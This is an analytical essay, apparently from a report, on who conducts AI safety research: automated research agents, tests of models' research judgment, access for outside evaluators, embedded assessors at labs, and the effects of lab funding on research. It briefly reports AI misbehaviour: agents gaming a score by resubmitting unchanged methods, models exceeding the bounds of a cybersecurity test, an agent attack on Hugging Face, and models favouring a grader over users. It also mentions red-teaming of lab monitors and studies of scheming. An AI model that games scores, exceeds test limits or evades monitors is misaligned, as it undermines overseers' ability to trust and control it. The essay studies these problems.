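The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing the behavior on only one test. With two tests, a method that achieved 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other would get √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, and a method that achieved zero on either one would get zero overall.

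The top method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is some reassurance for outsiders who have to experiment on small models.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20 percent.

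The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents reported the best of roughly 150 methods. The highest of that many noisy scores is likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. I find another of their results more informative. When they compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, the human ideas gave no advantage.

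The price may matter most to outsiders. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs at $3 per GPU-hour would add $225. The total, about $1,200, would pay a human researcher for eight hours. It excludes the literature survey and the computing time for the tests.

Cheap agents could also make research less varied. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95 percent used one family of training methods. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which all the agents had read. If hundreds of outside groups use the same few models as researchers, they may converge on the same methods without any lab intending it.

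Screening proposals for novelty may fix the problem. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues had another model reject proposals that weren't new enough. The winning methods then scored well above the human ideas on novelty and did at least as well on the main tests. On a separate audit of the models' behavior, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts by having another model read the agents' work, and none of them became a reported method.

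In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score on the ten failures to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. An outside group could probably have paid for the agent, but only Anthropic had the unfinished model.

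### Can models tell which research is worth doing?

In all ten failures, the agents had tests that showed whether they were making progress. Much safety research has no such test, so someone has to judge whether a project is worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models make that judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The paper kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt strongly confident.

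Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60 percent of the time. It got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, while random guessing would get 46, give or take about 5. Almost all the models scored too close to chance for the test to show that they had any judgment, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents.

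With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

The test also can't show whether the human researchers were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. A model that spotted a good but unfashionable idea would lose points for it. If funders or labs trained models to do well on such a test and then used them to choose projects, they could reinforce whatever experienced researchers already prefer.

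*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested another kind of judgment and got a very different result. The model receives a research problem and decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate agent writes the code. *TasteVal* measures how much compute the model needs to match the best human expert on the task. Across eight tasks in AI development, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 43 percent as much compute, and each run cost roughly a thirtieth as much.

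The two results are compatible. Sherburn, like Chen and colleagues, gave the models a problem and a score to aim for, whereas in TASTE the models had to compare ideas that nobody had tried. None of Sherburn's tasks was specifically about safety, but designing good experiments is useful in safety research too.

Models also do worse at ordinary research work than these scores suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model is far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers, and reports no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

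### Who gains from automated research?

One forecast is that automation will widen the labs' lead. If compute can do the work of researchers, the organizations with the most compute will have the most research capacity, and their agents will run on better models than outsiders can buy. In interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 participants gave a clear view on whether labs would release models that can speed up AI research. Half expected labs to keep them internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments people make than of what the field as a whole believes.

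Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour on one GPU. But some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and each attempt to fix one could require many long, expensive runs.

The opposite forecast is based on the small size of most outside groups. An agent that costs $4 an hour would help a graduate student, who has to choose one question, much more than it would help a lab with a hundred safety researchers, which can already work on many at once. In an early example, Claude Fable carried out Elie's study of the Jacobian lens in open models almost by itself.

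The balance depends on how much of a project's cost is labor. Suppose each of the three projects in the table above also takes 20 days of a researcher's time, at $1,200 a day, and agents could do the same work in the same number of hours for $4 an hour.

| Project | Cost with a human researcher | Cost with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing an open-weight model | $24,000 | $640 |
| Training 420 sparse autoencoders | $64,000 | $41,000 |
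| Repeating a frontier training run | $210 million | $210 million |

Agents would cut the cost of the probing project by 97 percent and that of the autoencoder project by about a third, but would not noticeably change the cost of the frontier run. These savings are overestimates for 2026, because someone still has to supervise the agents. But the pattern should hold, which implies that automation will help outsiders most with the kind of work they could already afford.

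Computing power will also help the labs with automated safety research. On a problem with a good public test, a lab could run a thousand agents against an outsider's five and would usually find the best method first. An outsider who expects this has a reason to work on less measurable problems, where extra agents help less and human judgment still matters. She might also write tests. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents have no target when a failure has no benchmark. If an outsider published a good test for a neglected failure, every lab could use its agents to work on that problem.

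### An automated research organization outside the labs

Some researchers want to pool these resources in an independent organization that would build automated safety researchers and share them. Thibodeau outlined such a plan for Coordinal Research, citing Anthropic's Jan Leike, who considers automated alignment research the most promising approach in the medium term.

Supporters argue that labs will mostly automate their own research agendas, so an outside organization should automate everyone else's. It could work directly with nonprofits and individual researchers, and it would have no colleagues building more powerful models. It would also let funders quickly turn several million dollars into safety research when there are too few experienced people to hire.

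The usual objection to doing automated safety research outside the labs is that it needs frontier models and a lot of compute, so anyone who wants to do it should join a lab. Supporters reply that the harder part is building the system that gives agents their tools, memory and instructions, which could take two years. They hope a good enough system would make today's models as useful for research as the next generation would be without it.

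Chen and colleagues have a little evidence for this. When they stopped the agents working on sycophancy from reading one another's results, the share of the possible improvement that the agents achieved fell from 23 to 17 percent. Removing the literature survey lowered it from 29 to 21 percent. Each comparison rests on a single run, so the differences could be due to chance. Both Chen and colleagues and Wen and colleagues have published their code, so a new organization wouldn't need to write its own from scratch.

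Thibodeau also warns that AI systems might sabotage automated safety research. An outside organization could help by checking the labs' automated results with different agents and models. But its best agents would probably still run on a lab's model, and the lab could raise the price or keep its strongest research model to itself. The organization could switch to open-weight models, but its automated researchers would then be weaker than the labs'.

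## Who may study closed frontier models

A company that keeps its model's parameters private decides who may test the model and how, and sometimes what they may publish about it. It can refuse access even to outsiders who could afford to study the model. Most people can use the model only through a chat window. In the autumn of 2026, a few outside researchers got desks inside Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to let in some others.

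### From the chat window to the company's records

The table lists kinds of access roughly from most common to rarest. An API, or programming interface, lets a researcher's code send prompts to the model for a fee.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Will the product ever give a distressed user dangerous advice? | How often does it do so in 10,000 controlled trials? |
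| Paid API | Do a developer's instructions change how often the model lies? | Could a little extra training make it malicious? |
| Fine-tuning | Does training on insecure code spoil its other answers? | What could it do with no safety training at all? |
| Helpful-only version (answers every request) | How much could it help someone make a biological weapon? | Does it behave well only when it recognizes a test? |
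| Internal activations | Does it misbehave once researchers suppress that recognition? | Which part of its training taught it to recognize tests? |
| Training data and copies saved during training | Did training reward deception? | Have the company's own AI agents evaded its controls? |
| Records of use inside the company | How often do the monitors flag an agent, and what happens next? | What did agents do that nobody recorded? |

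In every row but the last, a researcher would need the access in the row below to answer the question on the right.

Access doesn't always come in this order. Anyone can examine the activations of an open-weight model, usually without seeing its training data. Labs also make exceptions for testers they choose. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave biology specialists access to a helpful-only model and let several organizations read a model's full written reasoning, where they could look for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on a test.

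Labs can also take access away, as OpenAI did when it closed fine-tuning to new users. API customers can test only the models a company chooses to release.

### When a test breaks the rules

A company's terms of use usually forbid people to bypass a model's safeguards or request dangerous material. But a researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to request that help. The company's monitors may mistake her for an attacker, and the company can close her account partway through the study. The risk of losing access gives her a good reason not to start the study if she needs the same model for other work.

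In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by reading their prompts, the proposal would let a trusted body such as a university vouch for researchers. Alternatively, the company could explain each ban and hear appeals.

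The labs have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers so that it also covered academic work on model safety. It also invites good-faith hackers to report security flaws, and pays for some reports. In August 2024 Anthropic began an invitation-only program that paid people for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics. Google started a separate reward program for AI flaws in October 2025, but the program excluded jailbreaks and directed people to report them through the feedback tools in Google's products.

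Rewards of this kind attract people who look for particular flaws. Someone who wants to measure how often a model flatters its users, or to publish an unflattering comparison of three companies, has no particular flaw to submit for a reward. None of these programs gave an outside body a say over account bans either. It is hard to know how much research the bans prevent, because there is no record of the studies that researchers were afraid to start.

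The labs have reasons for caution, especially about deeper access. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes run with lowered safeguards. Evaluators can also have security problems. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models from METR earlier that year, according to METR's *Updates*, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. A safe harbor would reduce the risk to outsiders of using the chat window and the API, but a lab would want much more than good faith before sharing a helpful-only model or its internal records.

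### Assessors inside the labs

Until recently, outside evaluators often got a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model might do harm inside the company long before release. The paper also argues that the danger depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model, and that a model may behave differently when it notices a test. Apollo's main example was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack arose much too early in development for any test of a final model to have covered it.

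After details of that attack came out, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access. An evaluator who works inside a lab on these terms is called an embedded assessor.

Anthropic announced its arrangement first. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR as the group with employee-like access and said the company was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives more of the terms. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can redact a few categories of information, such as customer data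 and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organizations. They publish their own findings, but under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* the company can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Each has a different job:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. They will write two public reports.
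- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems.
- Goodfire, which had just published its work on single neurons, will use interpretability to help monitor and debug training.

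Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions of its access in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers compute costs. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings and can hear disputes.

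Apollo's staff can talk to OpenAI employees but can't freely publish what they learn that way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule, which requires either that OpenAI formally confirm the information or that Apollo establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Critics thought this fell well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to interview staff. She valued interviews because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce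 agrees with the critics on the main point, describing its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

These terms are still much better than those OpenAI offered a year earlier. In November 2025, it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications before release, and its sample contract treated even the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential.

### Do assessors go easy on their hosts?

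A group that needs a lab's permission to work might study only what the lab wants studied, and might soften what it writes. Some of the best evidence for this comes from METR, which in early 2026 assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies had no right to approve the final report, but any of them could have left the project without the public finding out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relationships affected METR's judgment. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

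METR listed leaving out weak and irrelevant claims among the effects of its relationships with the companies. Such cuts are ordinary editing, but METR would presumably have kept some of those claims in a report on companies it had no relationship with. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The second objection seems more serious, because Anthropic compared its scheme to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and a bank can't make its examiners leave.

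Even so, METR has published several criticisms of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report about AI that automates AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. At least in this case, the lab responded to criticism by giving the critic more access, and METR staff were working inside Anthropic three months later.

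Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and internal statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

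Embedded testers have also caused both companies smaller embarrassments. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with someone from Redwood Research, had also found new vulnerabilities. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that models could increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' requests as reinforcement learning continued.

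Access does not silence assessors, but it could still suppress some of their criticism. We see only the criticism that gets published, and nobody has compared reports by the same evaluator with and without access to the same company.

The evidence that labs influence what assessors study is clearer. OpenAI gave each of its four groups a topic, although METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. Still, before this agreement Apollo was already studying whether models scheme against their developers, and Transluce was already evaluating model behavior, so OpenAI may have picked those two for work they wanted to do anyway. Transluce has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI declined. That record should show more directly how far a lab steers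 its assessors.

### What the public gets to see

The most important refusal so far was over evidence rather than conclusions. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data. It concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

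METR could state its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study, which is much broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The difference may be because the work began before that announcement.

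A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

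Anthropic's reason is hard to dismiss. If the evidence includes methods for building better models faster, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was investigating. Still, readers have to judge the finding largely by METR's reputation. That may be reasonable, especially since METR was open about the redactions, but a rival group that doubted the estimate couldn't repeat the analysis.

### Are findings from outside already out of date?

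Some researchers conclude instead that work done without access hardly matters. They are right about questions specific to one company. Nobody outside Anthropic could have estimated what share of its acceleration came from AI, or learned that its private report was less confident than its public one. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI's monitors would catch an agent that tried to disable them.

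Many safety questions, however, are about how language models work in general, and outsiders have answered some of those first. Betley's team needed only a paid fine-tuning service to find emergent misalignment, and the academics who tried sparse autoencoders on random networks didn't need any lab's permission. Results from older or smaller models may not hold for the newest ones, but other researchers can check them, and labs can test them on their own models.

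Even Transluce, an embedded assessor, can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, so its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has released. Its private findings may be more current, but other researchers won't be able to build on them.

### An advantage for a few groups

Being chosen as an assessor helps a group get chosen again. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before it got desks there, and Apollo's pilot builds on its earlier work with OpenAI. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Funders may simply have thought its work was good, but access makes that work possible and draws attention to it. NPR reported that METR's study of Anthropic prompted new calls for regulation. This is cumulative advantage much as Merton described it, except that the advantage comes from access to a lab instead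 of equipment such as a telescope or particle accelerator.

The benefits can extend to a group's other research. METR says the companies it has worked with provide access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Assessors also learn which problems the labs take seriously and which experiments have already failed. Confidentiality rules may stop them from sharing this knowledge, but it will probably still influence which projects they choose next.

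Few small groups could take such a place if a lab offered one. METR's study took about 28 person-weeks. At $1,200 per researcher per day, that comes to $168,000, and six people from Apollo working full time for four months would cost about $620,000. An assessor that turns down the lab's money to protect its independence has to raise those sums elsewhere. It also has to meet the lab's security requirements, which are reasonable but favor organizations that already have security staff.

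Labs can't host every outside researcher, and it makes sense to start with groups that have done this kind of work before. But placing a seventh METR employee at Anthropic doesn't help a graduate student whose account might be suspended next month. The protections that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would cost a lab much less than an embedded team and would reach far more people, though they would open up only what is listed in the first few rows of the table.

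## Grants, fellowships and jobs from the labs

Only a few dozen people will ever work as embedded assessors. Far more researchers take a lab's money, train under its staff or hope to be hired by it, and any of these could lead them toward the lab's priorities without being told to pursue them. But philanthropists funded safety research before the labs had grant schemes, so a lab that pays an outsider to study interpretability may be supporting a topic that somebody else had already made popular.

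### OpenAI's list of topics

In December 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, offered $10 million to outside researchers. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was a partner in the program. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, his organization, Schmidt Futures, provided at least half of the money.

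Applicants proposed their own projects, but OpenAI named the directions it most wanted to fund. The first was weak-to-strong generalization, or how a strong model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it. The team had just published a paper on this. Interpretability came next, then scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems.

OpenAI asked little of its grantees, who had to send a short email every quarter and make their results public at the end. It also planned to invite them to office hours and to a Slack workspace with its own researchers. It generally hoped to pay compute money directly to students, so that they, not their universities, would decide how to use it.

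In May 2024, five months after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. A student on a one-year fellowship could have spent most of the year on a question chosen by people who had since left. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, went to Anthropic. Wen and colleagues later gave the same question to their automated researchers, so in this case the topic seems to have depended more on a small group of people than on a company.

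### Lab money that others hand out

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund that its member companies and several philanthropists set up in 2023. The Fund chooses topics by issuing calls for proposals. In 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million. The calls covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. The California Institute of Technology was funded to develop software that detects dangerous proteins that mimic known ones, and Apollo Research to build monitors that check an agent's visible behavior for scheming, without access to its internals.

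All the Forum's members have an interest in those subjects, and none of the subjects is awkward for one member in particular. A researcher who wanted to compare how honestly the labs report their own safety tests would probably have to look for funding elsewhere.

OpenAI has also committed $7.5 million (£5.6 million) to a program it doesn't run, the UK's Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million in total, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. OpenAI's share is about a fifth. The company said its money would not influence which projects were chosen, and the government's AISI oversees the selection. In the first round, AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. The winning projects come from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science, a wider range than OpenAI's 2023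 list suggested. This is only one round, and AISI set out to attract several disciplines, but it shows that a lab can pay for outside research without choosing the questions.

### Anthropic's fellows

The Anthropic Fellows Program gives the lab much more say over the research. Anthropic planned it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. By the autumn of 2026 more than 200 had taken part, and a fellowship now lasts four months. Anthropic describes the work as research on "some of Anthropic's highest priority AI safety research questions". Fellows have some freedom, but each picks from projects pitched by Anthropic's researchers and develops the chosen one with the mentor who proposed it.

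Fellows receive $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute, according to an advertisement for the 2026 cohorts. At those rates, a four-month fellowship costs about $125,000, not counting the mentor's time. Two hundred fellowships would cost $25 million, two and a half times the budget of OpenAI's Fast Grants.

At $3 an hour, the compute money would buy about 20,000 GPU-hours over the four months. That is enough to train several hundred sparse autoencoders on a mid-sized open model, but far too little to repeat a frontier training run. Anthropic expects fellows to rely mainly on open models and public APIs and to aim for a public result such as a paper, so other outsiders can usually check their work. The schedule probably also favors experiments that can yield a paper in four months over theory that may take three years.

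Over 65 percent of fellows have published work from the program. According to the advertisement, over 80 percent of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and the two figures may count different things, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the program is getting worse.

Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the fellowship program no longer focuses exclusively on AI safety, so the program's growth overstates the growth in safety research.

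Google DeepMind researchers mentor newcomers through MATS, the training program whose fellows worked on SAEBench with Neel Nanda. In May 2024, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million for two rounds of MATS (*AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). When a MATS fellow works on a DeepMind mentor's idea, a philanthropist may be paying for research that follows a lab's agenda, which a list of each paper's funders would not show.

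### When a project is also a job application

More than 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts went on to full-time safety jobs at Anthropic. If that rate held for all 200 fellows, about 70 would take such jobs, more than the roughly 50 full-time positions that Anthropic estimated in 2024 for one entire branch of interpretability. Anthropic says it has helped many others into safety jobs elsewhere, but gives no number.

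We have no similar count of how many people the labs hire from independent safety groups. The closest figure comes from an earlier study of AI research in general, which found that about a quarter of researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Individual cases are easy to find, such as Hoagy Cunningham, who moved to Anthropic after the 2023 autoencoder paper. The labs also recruit where safety researchers gather. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Four other large AI companies together sent fewer than half as many.

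A junior researcher who hopes for a job at a frontier lab has a good reason to work on the same problems as the lab. Anthropic tells applicants that it cares much more about their research ability than their credentials. This is fairer to people without a doctorate, but it also makes every public project a work sample. A lab's interpretability team can quickly judge a paper that extends its own method, but it may not know how to assess an unfamiliar theory, even a good one. An applicant may choose the lab's topics sincerely, because she takes its interest in them as evidence that they matter.

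The prospect of a lab job would influence many people who never get one. If ten students choose a topic hoping a lab will hire them and it hires one, the other nine have still spent a year on that topic and will probably use the same skills in their next project.

The 35 percent figure doesn't measure how often this happens. People who apply to Anthropic probably liked its research already, and some would have chosen the same topics if the company had never hired anyone. To separate prior interest from the company's influence, we would need to know what applicants planned to study before they applied, or what they would study with several years of guaranteed funding.

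There is some evidence that money and mentors limit researchers' choices more generally. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human subjects. Most thought it valuable, but many did little of it. They mainly blamed a lack of time, funding and access to participants, and many described tensions with their mentors, institutions or sectors. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". About 71 percent of those surveyed worked in academia, so we can't attribute all of this pressure to the labs.

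### What the schemes make possible

Some of this research would not have happened without the labs' money. AISI turned down more than 700 applications to the Alignment Project, including 41 it thought promising enough for a full proposal. With so many applications turned down, a lab that pays for another project is probably adding to the total amount of research rather than just replacing another funder.

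The schemes also support people whom a university might reject. Anthropic's fellows need no doctorate, previous publications or experience in machine learning, and successful ones have come from physics and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Fast Grants were open to researchers who had never worked on alignment. A fellow who leaves after four months with a paper and a good reference may later disagree with the lab that trained her.

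Mentors inside a lab also know which problems come up in practice. One fellow developed a way to block a class of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. An outsider could have had the same idea but would have struggled to find out whether it met a real need. Other fellows released tools that researchers with no connection to Anthropic can now use to trace a model's internal steps.

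These are good reasons for the schemes to continue, but weaker reasons for them to fund most of the field. A lab's mentors will propose problems they can notice from inside the company, and a flaw in the company's own incentives is harder to notice from there, or at least harder to propose as a project.

### Do papers with company money do better?

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified their funders from the acknowledgments, where researchers usually name them. Companies funded less than 1 percent of the papers in 1998, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. The table covers papers from 2018 to 2022.

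| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 |
| Only from public or nonprofit sources | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 |

The typical industry-funded paper thus had about twice as many citations as one with other funding. The study's headline figures make the gap look larger, with 12 percent of industry-funded papers reaching a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded papers. But the study calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers, so the citation threshold differs between groups. Industry-funded papers had an h5-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each. Papers with other funding needed 893 citations to count. Unfunded papers needed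 only 380, and still just 2 percent reached that threshold, so their disadvantage is real.

The evidence that industry-funded research is insular is weaker. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than average, but papers with other funding and papers with none cited their own groups even more disproportionately. Industry-funded papers' ten most-cited fields received 77 percent of their citations, compared with 75 percent for papers with other funding and 72 percent for unfunded papers. The work that industry-funded papers cited was 4.8 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for unfunded papers.

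Companies may fund researchers who were already doing well. They also tend to support popular fields such as language processing and computer vision, and some of the papers they pay for introduce widely used software or datasets that their users then cite. The study did not match papers by topic, author or year, so it lacks the kind of fair comparison that Azoulay and colleagues made. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and take it to mean that funding accounts for 13.3 percent of the variation. The correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 percent.

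The acknowledgments also omit some kinds of support. Company staff may not thank their employer for a grant, and academics may forget to mention free API credits. The data end in 2022 and cover AI as a whole, with companies such as Meta and Nvidia among the funders, so they are weak evidence about safety research under the frontier labs.

An earlier study, which Gnewuch and Ruas cite, found that 59 percent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. Such ties can be old or trivial, but policy experts worry about them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on how companies influence American AI policy. In 10 of them, the experts named "academic capture", in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials.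 The interviewers had shown them a table of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some of these answers. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American policy.

### The funders who came first

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has funded AI safety research since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Its money comes mainly from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022, more than a year before OpenAI's Fast Grants, Open Philanthropy recommended $15.7 million for alignment projects that used deep learning. It sorted them into interpretability, better ways of using human feedback, and measuring and forecasting risks. The first two are close to items on OpenAI's later list. If an academic who received one of these grants was still studying interpretability in 2024, OpenAI can hardly have drawn her to it.

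The movement behind much of this money also gave the field some of its habits of thought. Effective altruism urges people to give their money and working lives to whatever does the most good, and many of its members concluded that this meant preventing an AI catastrophe. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how these ideas spread. An epistemic culture is a community's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge, and they found four places where newcomers to AI safety pick it up:

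- online communities, including web forums and career advice
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive
- research papers
- prize competitions

None of these depends on a lab. A student might form firm views about which problems matter by reading a forum, asking a career adviser what to work on and entering a contest, all before she meets anyone from Anthropic. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

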